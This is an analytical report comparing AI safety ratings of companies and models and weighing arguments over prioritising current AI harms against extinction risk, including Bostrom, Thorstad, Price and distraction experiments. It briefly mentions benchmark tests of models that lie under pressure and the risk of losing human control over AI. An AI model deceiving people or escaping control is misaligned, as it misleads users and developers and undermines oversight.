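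The separate hazard grades are useful because an overall percentage can hide a dangerous weakness. If each of the twelve categories had 1,000 of the private prompts, a system that gave unacceptable answers to 100 weapons prompts and made no other mistakes would fail 10% of the weapons prompts but only 0.8% of all prompts. Separate grades also let a parent look up the grade for suicide and self-harm and ignore the one for defamation.

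According to MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, the grades are generally relative to the observed safety of two openly available systems. If those two systems often gave dangerous advice, another system could earn a good grade by doing so less often. The test measures replies to prepared prompts, so a chatbot that passes might still behave badly after weeks of conversation with a distressed user.

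AI Lab Watch ranks companies mainly on catastrophic risk, but none of these projects ranks them mainly on current harms. One possible reason, according to Stanford HAI, is that fairness and privacy lack the standardised data needed to track progress over time, and developers of leading models rarely report results on responsible AI benchmarks. Compilers find it easier to rank companies on how they prepare for extinction than on bias, which happens every day, because they can grade published plans.

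### A rating of disclosure

Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies from 0 to 100 on whether they disclose 100 items about their models, and does not judge harm. One item in the first edition was the wages a developer pays for data labour. A company would get that point only if it disclosed the wages, whether they were high or low.

| Edition | Companies | Average score |
|---|---|---|
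| October 2023 | 10 | 37 |
| 2024 | 14 | 58 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 40 |

The first two editions used the same indicators, according to *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024), so the improvement between them is fairly easy to interpret. The later fall is harder to interpret because the team changed the indicators in the latest edition and made several of them more demanding, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). That edition also scored Alibaba, DeepSeek, xAI and Midjourney for the first time. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) nonetheless concludes that earlier progress has deteriorated, and finds companies most secretive about their training data and computing power.

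Companies that the index had scored before also did worse. According to Stanford University (2025), Mistral's score fell from 55 to 18 out of 100. This is awkward for Mistral, which objected to the Future of Life Institute's index by telling Axios that it is a risk when a few companies decide behind closed doors what is safe for everyone else. Customers can add their own safety controls to Mistral's models, but they need some information about how the models are made to choose the right controls, and Mistral's score suggests that it discloses little.

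Transparency helps both people studying bias, who need to know what data went into a model, and people worried about catastrophe, who need to know what testers found. But a high transparency score doesn't make a product safe, and readers can't tell from it which company is least dangerous.

### The Center for AI Safety's dashboard

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) runs the dashboard that supplied one of the Future of Life Institute's Current Harms indicators. According to CAIS's *AI Safety Newsletter #66*, the dashboard has separate leaderboards for text, vision and risk. Readers can therefore see whether more capable models are also riskier, which a single combined score would hide.

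The risk score is the unweighted average of the six tests and doesn't separate current harms from catastrophic ones. Cutting a model's score on the virology test from 100 to 40 would lower the average by 10 points. The same cut on the test of needless harm in text adventures would lower it just as much, though helping someone make a pathogen is much worse than mistreating a fictional character.

The tests all measure how a model behaves when it has a chance to do something wrong. A model that lies under pressure might mislead a customer today or its developers in a few years, so a sharp line between current and future harm would be artificial for this kind of evidence. CAIS calls the tests measures of "high-risk behaviors", while the Future of Life Institute puts all six under Current Harms, so which side of the argument the results support depends on who publishes them.

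CAIS runs the tests itself on every model, which makes the comparison fairer than one based on companies' own reports. But the score doesn't measure a company's security, its plans or how it responds when something goes wrong.

### An assessment without scores

The International AI Safety Report 2026 is a review of the scientific evidence by a large group of experts under Yoshua Bengio. It sorts risks by whether they arise from people misusing AI, from AI malfunctioning, or from changes to society caused by AI's wide use, and it gives no grades.

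This arrangement puts current harms and catastrophic risks in the same categories. Misuse covers both fake sexual images and biological weapons, and malfunctions include both unreliable answers and loss of human control over AI. The systemic risks include effects on jobs and on people's ability to think and decide for themselves, which company ratings mostly leave out.

The report gives readers a fuller account of the evidence, including how strong it is and where experts disagree, and they don't have to accept anyone's judgment of how a suicide weighs against a small chance of extinction. But a parent can't use it to decide which chatbot to avoid. It also puts little pressure on any particular company, since no executive has to explain a bad grade. It is probably most useful to governments deciding which problems deserve attention.

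### Why Meta's standing varies so much

Anthropic leads both ratings of catastrophic preparedness and the Future of Life Institute's index, so its results show little about how the ratings differ. Meta's results vary much more across the three.

| Rating | Date | Meta's result |
|---|---|---|
| SaferAI | July 2025 | 22%, third, just ahead of Google DeepMind (20%) |
| AI Lab Watch | July 2025 | 5%, fourth of seven, far behind Google DeepMind (21%) |
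| Foundation Model Transparency Index | December 2025 | 31, down from 60, against an average of 40 |
| Future of Life Institute, overall | July 2026 | D+, fourth of nine |
| Future of Life Institute, Current Harms | July 2026 | D- |

The first two ratings date from the same month and both concern catastrophe, so neither a change in Meta's conduct nor a different view of current harms can explain the gap. Meta's scores in the Future of Life Institute's table from that month may help explain it. Meta scored 33% for risk identification, the highest of the five companies in the table and ahead of Anthropic's 28%, but only 13% for covering known risks and 0% for looking for unknown ones.

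Nearly all of Meta's 33% must therefore have come from the rest of the dimension, risk modelling, which means describing how a model's abilities could lead to harm. If risk modelling had the remaining 40% of the weight, Meta scored about 70% on it. AI Lab Watch gave Meta 1% for risk assessment, where it looks for tests that show whether a model is dangerous. The two results are compatible because Meta had described well how a disaster might happen but had shown little testing of whether its own models could cause one. About 85% of the few points AI Lab Watch gave Meta overall were for safety research.

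Meta's transparency score fell only partly because the indicators became stricter. The average score fell by 18 points, but Meta's fell by 29, from slightly above average in 2024 to well below it by the end of 2025.

An investor who saw only SaferAI's ranking in July 2025 might have thought Meta was about as careful as Google DeepMind. For a company like Meta, whose documents are better than its testing record, I would put more trust in AI Lab Watch, because a test can reveal a danger that the company didn't foresee when it wrote its framework. SaferAI's rating is more useful for finding out what a company has promised and whether it later weakens the promise.

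### What each design puts into its total

Whoever chooses the criteria does some of the weighing, even when every criterion counts equally. The table therefore also names someone under "who sets the weights" for ratings that use a plain average.

| Project | What it rates | Which harms count | Who sets the weights | One total? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Index | Companies | Current and catastrophic | The Future of Life Institute for domains, reviewers for indicators | Yes, a letter |
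| SaferAI | Companies' safety frameworks | Catastrophic | SaferAI, which publishes them | Yes, a percentage |
| AI Lab Watch | Companies | Catastrophic, above all existential | Stein-Perlman, who publishes them | Yes, a percentage |
| Global Index on Responsible AI | Countries | Mainly threats to human rights | The Global Center on AI Governance | Yes, out of 100 |
| AILuminate | Chat systems | Mostly current, with one category on weapons | MLCommons, partly through its choice of prompts | Yes, plus a grade for each hazard |
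| Foundation Model Transparency Index | Companies' disclosures | None directly | The Stanford team, through its choice of 100 indicators | Yes, out of 100 |
| Center for AI Safety's risk score | Models | Current and catastrophic, mixed together | The center, which counts six tests equally | Yes, from 0 to 100 |
| International AI Safety Report | Evidence about AI risks | Current and catastrophic, side by side | Nobody | No |

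## The arguments for putting one side first

In March 2023, more than a year before it published its first index, the Future of Life Institute released an open letter urging AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. More than 1,000 researchers and technology leaders signed it, according to Goudarzi (2023). The letter cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on the harms of large language models by Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who publicly objected.

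They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarking, but thought these were overshadowed by "fearmongering and AI hype", according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. In a passage quoted by Axbom (2023), they called the institute a longtermist organisation. Longtermists believe that protecting the far future is among the most important moral tasks of the present. Mitchell objected more bluntly in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*: "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have."

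In May, more than 350 researchers, executives and others signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. They included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. The journal Nature responded in June with an editorial, *Stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, arguing that talk of all-powerful AI helped technology firms attract investment, weakened the case for regulation and let a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the debate.

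Part of this dispute is about facts, above all whether talk of extinction distracts people from current harms. Even if it doesn't, people still have to decide which danger is more deserving of limited money and skilled staff.

### Stakes, irreversibility and neglect

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), the philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the best-known case for putting existential risk first. He judged a risk's seriousness by how many people it threatens, how badly it would affect them and how likely it is. By this measure, a risk that would end humanity is worse than any other equally likely risk, because it threatens everyone alive and everyone who might have lived later.

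Bostrom borrowed a thought experiment from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Unlike most people, Parfit thought the step from 99% to 100% was a far greater loss than the step from peace to 99%, because survivors could rebuild and the Earth may stay habitable for another billion years.

Extinction is also irreversible. Nobody could learn from it and change the rules afterwards, so people would have to take adequate precautions before the first failure.

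Bostrom's remaining argument is that extinction risk is neglected. A country that pays to reduce it gets only a small part of the benefit. The rest goes to foreigners and to people not yet born, who cannot pay for it, so every country has a reason to spend too little. In 2012 Bostrom also found very few academic papers on the subject. Neglect matters because the first few researchers on a problem can usually achieve more than the next few hundred.

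The argument for putting existential risk first because it is neglected is weaker for AI now that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have published more than 100 safety papers between them. But the incentive to leave the cost of reducing that risk to others hasn't changed.

Toby Ord made a similar case in *The Precipice* (2020), where he estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe this century, from all causes, at about one in six. He thinks humanity is passing through an unusually dangerous period, after which the risk could fall and stay low.

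Bostrom also gives a reason to prevent extinction that doesn't depend on counting people who don't exist yet. He cites the philosopher Robert Adams, who saw humanity's future as a shared project that people owe some loyalty. Someone with that view could object to extinction because it would end science, art and the search for a fairer society. But Bostrom accepts that moral theories differ on how bad extinction would be and how much priority preventing it deserves.

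### How small a cut in risk is worth 1,000 lives

Expected value is a common way to compare a certain benefit with an uncertain one. It multiplies the size of a benefit by the chance of getting it. Suppose one programme would certainly prevent 1,000 deaths and another would slightly reduce the chance that everyone dies. Counting only the 8.2 billion people alive today, the two are equally good when

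Cut in extinction risk = 1,000 ÷ 8,200,000,000 ≈ 1.2 in 10 million

A programme that lowered the risk from 1% to 0.999988% would meet this standard. The calculation counts every death equally and treats a small chance of saving many people as no worse than the certainty of saving a few. Anyone who prefers the certain benefit would demand a larger reduction in risk.

The comparison is more useful when it includes costs. Malaria charities can save a life for about $5,000, so $1 billion could save about 200,000 lives. To do as much good with the same money, a programme against extinction would have to cut the risk by about 1 in 41,000. Nobody knows how to measure whether a programme has achieved a reduction that small.

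Counting future people greatly increases the value of reducing extinction risk. Bostrom's cautious scenario has a billion people living on Earth at any time for another billion years. If each lives for a century, that makes 10^16 lives. Preventing 1,000 deaths would then be worth no more than cutting extinction risk by 1 in 10 trillion. By the same reasoning, cutting the risk by one millionth of a percentage point would be worth 100 million lives, more than preventing almost any current harm would save.

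### Thorstad's objections to the arithmetic

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks such sums greatly exaggerate the value of reducing existential risk. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), he accepts for the sake of argument that future lives count as much as present ones, but objects to how Bostrom and others estimate how many lives reducing the risk would save.

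Bostrom's millionth of a percentage point refers to the chance of surviving for the whole billion years. Even a chance that small would require the risk to stay below about two in a million in each of ten million centuries. Many longtermists put the risk in this century alone at 15% to 20%, roughly 100,000 times higher. People today may be able to reduce the risk in their own century, but they have little control over what happens a thousand centuries from now.

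Later dangers also reduce the value of surviving the present one. If each century carries a 20% risk of extinction, humanity can expect to survive about four more centuries. Bostrom's scenario then contains about 4 billion future lives instead of 10 million billion, and reducing extinction risk by his millionth of a percentage point is worth about 40 lives instead of 100 million.

Thorstad applied the same correction to a published estimate for a $250 billion programme that would cut the risk of a biological catastrophe by 1%. One version of the original estimate put the cost at $18 to $50 per year of life saved. Allowing for a total risk of 20% a century raised the cost to between $7,100 and $20,000. If the programme reduced the biological risk only in this century, the cost rose to between $35,000 and $100,000. The best global health charities can save a year of life for about $100.

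This objection is weaker if AI accounts for most of the total risk, because permanently removing the largest danger would make every later century safer, while removing a small one would leave humanity exposed to all the larger ones.

Thorstad's last objection is that the future population may be much smaller than the Earth could support. Birth rates have fallen below replacement level in most rich countries. In one projection he cites, world fertility settles at 1.66 children per woman and only 20 to 30 billion more people are ever born, even without a disaster.

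The table shows how these assumptions change the cut in extinction risk that would be worth 1,000 lives.

| Whom one counts | Lives at stake | Cut in risk worth 1,000 lives |
|---|---|---|
| People alive today | 8.2 billion | 1 in 8.2 million |
| Future births if fertility settles at 1.66 | Up to 30 billion | 1 in 30 million |
| Ten billion people a century, with a 20% risk in each | 40 billion | 1 in 40 million |
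| Ten billion people a century, with a 1% risk in each | 1 trillion | 1 in 1 billion |
| Bostrom's billion people for a billion years | 10 million billion | 1 in 10 trillion |

In Bostrom's scenario, future people outnumber those alive today by more than a million to one. With ten billion people and a 20% risk in each century, the ratio is only about five to one. Thorstad's corrections therefore remove most of the astronomical value, but they do not affect the 8.2 billion people in the first row.

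His argument also implies that if humanity faces high risks in every century, reducing the risk in this century is worth less, because there is less future to protect. People who warn that extinction is likely may therefore be weakening their own case for putting extinction risk first.

The obvious reply is Ord's idea that the period of danger is temporary. If humanity could reach a lasting safe state after this century, getting through the century would be worth far more. Even a 1% chance of Bostrom's full billion years is worth 100 trillion lives, so the cut in risk worth 1,000 lives falls to 1 in 100 billion.

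Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall so far and stay there, since a few careless generations could undo the work of thousands before them. It is also unsatisfying to let a 1% guess about the next billion years determine how to spend money now. People who want to put extinction first would do better to start their argument with the people already alive, whose number is known.

### Whether the probabilities are good enough to use

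Even if people agree on how many lives are at stake, calculating the expected loss also requires a probability of existential catastrophe. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in July 2024 that nobody has a usable estimate of that probability, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology.

Insurers can estimate the risk of a car accident because they have records of many similar drivers. Astronomers can estimate the risk of a huge asteroid strike, which nobody has seen, because they know how often small asteroids hit and understand the physics. AI has no comparable record or theory, so forecasters have to rely on judgement. In a 2022 tournament, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median forecasting specialist put it at 0.38%.

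A good record in other forecasts doesn't show whose estimate of existential risk to believe. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. The second would exaggerate a one-in-a-million danger ten thousandfold. Yet under a common scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show with confidence that the first was better.

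They also object on democratic grounds. In their view, a government that stops people from publishing AI models takes something valuable from them and so owes them a reason they could reasonably be expected to accept, which a forecaster's hunch is not. They recommend policies that would do some good even if the risk of extinction were negligible, and they reject restrictions on AI development, which they think would probably increase the risk.

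That last claim is open to their own objection. In a comment on the essay, published at AI Snake Oil, Aryeh Englander asked whether uncertainty weakens the arguments on both sides. If nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to be confident that restrictions would raise it. He also asked why policies should have to do good if the risk is negligible but not if it is high.

An unreliable estimate also does not justify acting as if the risk were zero. Bostrom pointed out that an analysis that finds a tiny risk may be mistaken. Suppose a study puts the risk at one in a billion, but there is a 1% chance that the study is wrong and the true risk is one in a thousand. The overall risk is then about one in 100,000, ten thousand times the study's figure.

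The disagreement in the tournament also matters less when deciding whether to test models carefully and prepare for accidents. With 8.2 billion people alive, a 3% risk represents 246 million expected deaths and a 0.38% risk represents 31 million, and either figure would justify those precautions. The comparison with 1,000 certain deaths requires an estimate of how much a particular safety programme would reduce the risk, which neither figure measures. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore strongest against precise comparisons and expensive restrictions, and does little to undermine cheap precautions.

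### Price's answer to Nature

Huw Price, a philosopher who helped lead Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, thought *Nature* had ignored a basic rule of safety. The rule, as Price (2023) stated it in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, is that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it.

His main example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers had warned that cold weather could make the seals in its rockets fail, but managers overruled them. NASA's managers were aiming for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while its engineers put the actual risk at about 1 in 100. With AI, the warnings come from many leading scientists, and eight billion lives are at stake.

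Price suggests commercial aviation as a minimum safety standard. It has about one serious accident in every 10 million flights, and he treats that rate as a crude upper limit on the acceptable risk of human extinction. A 1 in 10 million risk of extinction means 820 expected deaths among people alive today, so Price's limit is close to the cut in risk that is worth 1,000 lives, though he derived it differently.

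A common objection is that such a rule would let anyone stop anything by describing a terrible enough disaster. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging, after a story in which a stranger demands money by promising an impossibly large reward. Price replies that the probabilities people have claimed for an AI disaster are far from tiny. Narayanan and Kapoor would say that those probabilities are guesses, so his reply depends on how much trust the experts deserve.

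Price also argues that the burden of proof should fall on those who want to dismiss the danger, because wrongly dismissing it could do so much harm. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden on those who want governments to restrict people's freedom. Both can be right, because they have different actions in mind. A company shouldn't need proof of danger before it pays for more testing, but a government should need much better evidence before it bans a technology that millions of people use.

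Price's rule shows that people should take extinction seriously, but not that it should come first. He doesn't claim that it should, and he concludes that people should care about both kinds of risk.

### Certain victims, justice and learning

One argument for putting current harms first is that they certainly have victims. Teenagers have found fake nude images of themselves online, for example, so no one has to estimate the probability that such harm will occur. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), two researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute, argued that experts had warned about AI's present dangers for years, and that concentrating on imagined future ones did a disservice to people the technology already affects.

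But people can be certain that a harm exists without knowing how to remedy it. Everyone can agree that a chatbot user killed himself and still not know which safeguard would have saved him. A fair comparison would consider how much each side's programmes are likely to achieve. Programmes against current harms have an advantage here, because people can find out how well they work.

That chance to learn is probably the best practical reason to put current harms first. If a company changes how its chatbot responds to suicidal users, researchers can check whether the responses improve and correct the change if they don't. After several rounds, a modest programme may do more good than an ambitious one that nobody can test. The objection, based on Bostrom's point about irreversibility, is that people most need to prepare in advance for dangers they can't learn from by trial and error. Working only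 where feedback is good would leave them exposed to the worst outcomes.

*Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, a reply to the extinction statement (2023), argued that a global priority should be urgent as well as important. It asked whether the signatories believed that existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, and said that if they did, the executives among them should shut down their data centres at once. This was a fair challenge to people building the technology they warned about, but their inconsistency doesn't show that the warning was false. The argument from urgency has also weakened since 2023, as the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model show.

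A different kind of argument for putting current harms first appeals to justice and doesn't depend on adding up lives. Companies profit from AI while other people bear much of the harm, often people with little power to refuse it. If a hiring tool unfairly rejects an applicant, the firms that built and used it owe that person a remedy. Funding research that might save someone else's descendants doesn't fulfill that duty. Thorstad mentions a similar view, that duties to repair past wrongs come before duties to improve the far future.

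This is a strong reason for a company to deal with the harm it causes, but it doesn't always favour current harms. A company that builds a system it may be unable to control also endangers people who never agreed to the risk and may gain nothing from the system. If it is unjust to expose job applicants to a biased program without their consent, it is hard to see why exposing eight billion people to a risk of death would be acceptable.

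DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* also argues that harm from AI results from the acts of people and corporations, so regulation should focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices. Talk of machines with minds of their own can obscure the responsibility of the executives who decide what to build and release. But one can worry about losing control of AI and still hold executives responsible, since they would also decide to build the uncontrollable system.

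Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres took the criticism further in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024). They argued that engineers can test a system built for a defined task, because they know what it is supposed to do and under what conditions, but cannot properly test one that is supposed to do everything. They traced the ambition to build such systems to a group of ideologies, including longtermism, that they considered rooted in twentieth-century eugenics. In their view, companies use the language of safety to avoid accountability while their products harm marginalised groups.

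The history may explain why some people neglect certain victims, but it can't show whether advanced AI is dangerous, because a belief with ugly origins may still be true. The point about testing is more persuasive, and it also supports some of the fears that Gebru and Torres criticise. If nobody can show that a very general system is safe, that is a reason not to build one, whether the worry is discrimination or extinction. Gebru and Torres conclude that researchers should work on defined tasks instead, which many people who fear extinction would welcome.

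### Dividing effort between the two

Several writers refuse to put either side first. Brauner and Chan (2023), in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, argued that concern about doomsday is no reason to stop talking about present harms. Yoshua Bengio wrote that catastrophic outcomes belong to a spectrum of harms that all need investment and oversight. But calling for attention to both leaves open how to divide a budget between them.

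Diminishing returns are a better reason to divide effort across both kinds of risk. Suppose the first engineer assigned to extinction risk does 3 units of good and the second does 1.5, while the first assigned to current harms does 2. A company with two engineers does 4.5 units of good by assigning both to extinction risk and 5 by assigning one to each, even though extinction risk is the more important problem in this example.

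The result depends on the two problems being roughly comparable. If the first engineer on extinction risk did a million units of good and the second did 500,000, nobody should work on anything else until the returns had fallen enormously. Someone who accepts Bostrom's largest estimates has little reason to divide effort equally. Thorstad's corrections and doubt about which moral theory is right both make splitting effort between the two much easier to defend.

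Supporters of a portfolio can still disagree about how much effort each side should get. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* recommended in 2025 that policymakers and researchers devote most of their time to more urgent risks while preparing for systems that match or surpass human abilities. That division is reasonable if such systems are far away, but it would be much less reasonable if they were two or three years away, because some of the preparation could take longer than that.

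### Agreeing on policies without agreeing on reasons

Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas (2021) proposed a way for the two sides to cooperate without settling how much weight each should get. They borrowed the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's idea of an incompletely theorised agreement, in which people support the same policy for different reasons. For example, someone worried about discrimination and someone worried about extinction can both want independent testing without agreeing on which matters more.

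Even in the dispute over the pause letter, both sides supported watermarking. The *Stochastic Parrots* researchers did so because they had already recommended such measures in 2021, while the Future of Life Institute included it in a letter about the dangers of much more powerful systems.

Agreements like this can break down over details. Two groups may both want independent testing but have money for only one test, so they have to choose between testing a model for racial bias and testing whether it helps users make a pathogen. The approach also doesn't help with policies that only one side wants, such as a ban on superintelligence.

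It would help to know whether the two sides disagree about values or about facts. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used AI models to break down the arguments of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, and found that optimists and pessimists about extinction differed mainly in their forecasts and their beliefs about cause and effect. The AI scientist Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both treated extinction as unacceptable, but they disagreed about how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from its failures. Values and definitions played a larger part in arguments about AI companions, where some guests doubted that comfort from a machine counts as real connection.

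This suggests that new evidence could narrow the dispute about extinction more than the dispute about some current harms. But podcast guests aren't a representative sample, and people who agree that extinction is unacceptable may still disagree about how much present suffering to accept in order to make it slightly less likely.

### What each position means for an index

Giving Existential Safety most of the weight in the Future of Life Institute's index would barely change the ranking, because six companies have an F in it. Someone who puts extinction first would find AI Lab Watch more useful, since it rates companies only on catastrophic risk.

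People who put current harms first on grounds of justice have reason to object to any weighted average. They can argue that a good safety framework does nothing for the children in Grok's images, so it shouldn't raise a grade that those images have lowered. Capping a company's overall grade based on its worst domain would fit this view better than giving current harms more weight. Many people who put extinction first would also prefer a cap, because they don't think a good privacy policy can make up for a reckless plan.

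A supporter of a portfolio could accept an average, but would want the weights to reward the improvements that do the most good for the effort. An index that followed Stix and Maas's approach might base its overall grade on practices that both sides want, such as outside testing and whistleblower protection, and report contested items, such as support for a ban on superintelligence, separately.

Whichever of these positions one accepts, an outcome's moral importance doesn't directly determine its weight in a company's grade. Even if extinction were a million times worse than every current harm combined, it wouldn't follow that Existential Safety should make up 99.9999% of the score, because a grade is meant to describe a company's conduct, and humanity's survival also depends on rival companies, governments and luck. A company can't stop its competitors from racing or its users from becoming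 ill. A fair index would grade the decisions a company can make, such as whether to monitor a new model before its own staff rely on it, or how its chatbot responds when users mention suicide.

The weight should also depend on how well reviewers can observe what they are grading. If they misjudge a company's preparations for advanced AI by one full letter grade, the overall score changes by 0.17 when that domain has a weight of one sixth, and by 0.5 when it has a weight of one half. The larger error exceeds the gap of 0.38 between Anthropic and OpenAI in July 2026. Extra weight on a poorly measured domain can therefore make the overall score less accurate, however important the domain is.

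If an index gives little weight to whatever is hard to observe, companies gain by keeping their worst weaknesses secret. Compilers can reduce that incentive by giving a low grade to any company that withholds evidence it could safely share. If companies let outside experts watch their safety drills, for example, the institute would have good reason to give Existential Safety more weight.

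## Whether attention to one takes attention from the other

According to the distraction argument, concern about existential risk draws attention and resources away from the harm that AI is already doing. If that is true, publicising a company's failure to prepare for extinction risks could hurt people whom its products are already harming, and an index that grades both would add to the distraction. One expert interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* suggested that existential risk might draw attention because stories about superintelligence are vivid and easy to tell, whether or not superintelligence poses the greatest risk.

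### The argument in steps

Critics have mostly made the argument in interviews and opinion pieces. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, rebuilt it as two premises and a conclusion. The first premise is that talk of existential risk from AI has four effects:

- Hype about AI and investment in it increase.
- Technology executives dominate public debate about AI policy while advocating self-regulation.
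- AI companies frame public discussion around future risks.
- Political leaders focus their legislative proposals on AI that may be developed later.

The second premise is that if talk of existential risk has these effects, it distracts from addressing the real harms AI causes today. The conclusion is that it does distract from addressing them.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it must reject a premise. Swoboda and colleagues ask whether each effect occurs, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone. Funding for generative AI did grow nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they think the success of ChatGPT explains both the investment and the worry about extinction. They also point out that more investment could pay for work on both kinds of risk.

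They conclude that the argument is largely unsupported, though they accept that some tradeoffs are real. For example, removing biased and toxic material from training data may reduce current harms but do nothing to prevent extinction. Their case relies heavily on individual examples from 2023 and 2024, and a lack of evidence that talk of extinction had an effect isn't evidence that it had none. One of them, Risto Uuk, also works for the Future of Life Institute, which has an interest in the argument being wrong.

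None of the four effects concerns what ordinary people worry about. Governments could stop funding work on bias even if the public remained just as concerned about it, and companies could use talk of extinction to avoid scrutiny without changing anyone's priorities. Evidence about the public, institutions and companies therefore has to be judged separately.

### What headlines about extinction do to public concern

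The best evidence about the public comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). The paper reports three online experiments, run between February and June 2024, with 10,800 different people in total. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

Each participant in the main treatment groups read five news headlines with their opening texts. One group read about existential risks, a second about immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, and a third about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in writing style wouldn't affect the answers.

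Participants then rated various outcomes. In the first experiment, they rated how likely AI was to cause each outcome "or be capable of causing" it. Hoes and Gilardi realised this wording could mix up probability and severity, so they added separate questions about how likely an outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be if it occurred. The third experiment used all three measures.

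The table compares people who read the existential headlines with the control group. The adjusted P value is roughly the chance of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the many hypotheses tested.

| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Difference | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | First | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
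| | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate risks | First | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks | Second | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate risks | Second | 1 to 10 | -0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

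The headlines made people somewhat more worried that AI could cause a catastrophe, and most of the results don't show that they became less worried about current harms. In the third experiment, people in every group thought immediate risks were more likely than existential ones, and that AI was more capable of causing the immediate ones. They rated the impact of both about equally.

The exception is the fall of 0.42 in the perceived impact of immediate harms in the second experiment, where the P value was just above the usual threshold of 0.05. People who have just imagined human extinction may well find a biased hiring tool less significant by comparison. The result didn't recur in the third experiment. The unadjusted P value there was 0.45, which implies a 95% confidence interval of about -0.2 to +0.4, so a fall as large as 0.42 looks unlikely in that sample. But the third experiment had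 no British participants, and its participants rated every outcome, while those in the second rated only one of each kind. These differences might explain part of the difference in results.

Hoes and Gilardi fairly conclude that they found no consistent evidence of distraction. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* goes further and treats their study as showing that the distraction claim is untrue. The rise of 0.18 in the first experiment fits the idea that worrying about one danger makes people more alert to others, but the third experiment gave much weaker evidence for it. In the University of Zurich's announcement, Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

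### What the experiments cannot show

A survey respondent can give both dangers the highest rating, but a minister with time for only one bill, or an editor with one front page, has to choose between them. Although Hoes and Gilardi asked some participants to rank outcomes, which forces a choice, their published test of the distraction argument uses the ratings.

The participants also answered after seeing five headlines just once. The critics worry about years of coverage, which the control group had lived through too. If that coverage had already reduced their concern about bias, the experiments couldn't have detected the loss. And paid participants in online surveys don't decide what regulators investigate or what foundations fund.

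No independent team appears to have repeated the experiments. In the closest newer work, *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people. They argue that campaigns about extinction haven't produced lasting public mobilisation, and that concern rises more when people hear about threats to jobs, relationships and mental health. They work for campaign and policy organisations, so they know what such messages are for but may favour results that suit their strategy.

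Their findings suggest that even if headlines about extinction don't affect concern about current harms, a campaign that spends its money on them might have persuaded more people with a different message. This is not the drawback critics usually describe, and it would give campaigners worried about extinction a reason to change their message, too.

### A renamed institute and two Californian laws

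Britain's AI Safety Institute is probably the best evidence that institutions can drop one set of concerns and keep the other. Its 2023 plans included studying biased outputs, dangerous capabilities and loss of control. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute has continued to fund alignment research.

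But the government wanted the institute to concentrate on security, rather than on extinction at the expense of current harms. The institute's priorities included fraud and child sexual abuse, which are already happening, as well as cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Ministers were also keen to present AI as a source of economic growth. In June 2025 the US government likewise removed the word "safety" from the name of its institute, which became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In both countries, security and competition seem to explain the change better than fear of extinction does.

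California's handling of AI legislation is evidence against a simple tradeoff between attention to current harms and attention to catastrophic risk. Swoboda and colleagues note that in 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill on catastrophic risk from the largest models while signing several on deepfakes and other fake content. In 2025 he signed laws on both kinds of risk within about two weeks of each other.

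| | SB 53 | SB 243 |
|---|---|---|
| Signed | 29 September 2025 | 13 October 2025 |
| Main concern | Catastrophic risk from the most advanced models | Harm to users of companion chatbots, especially children |
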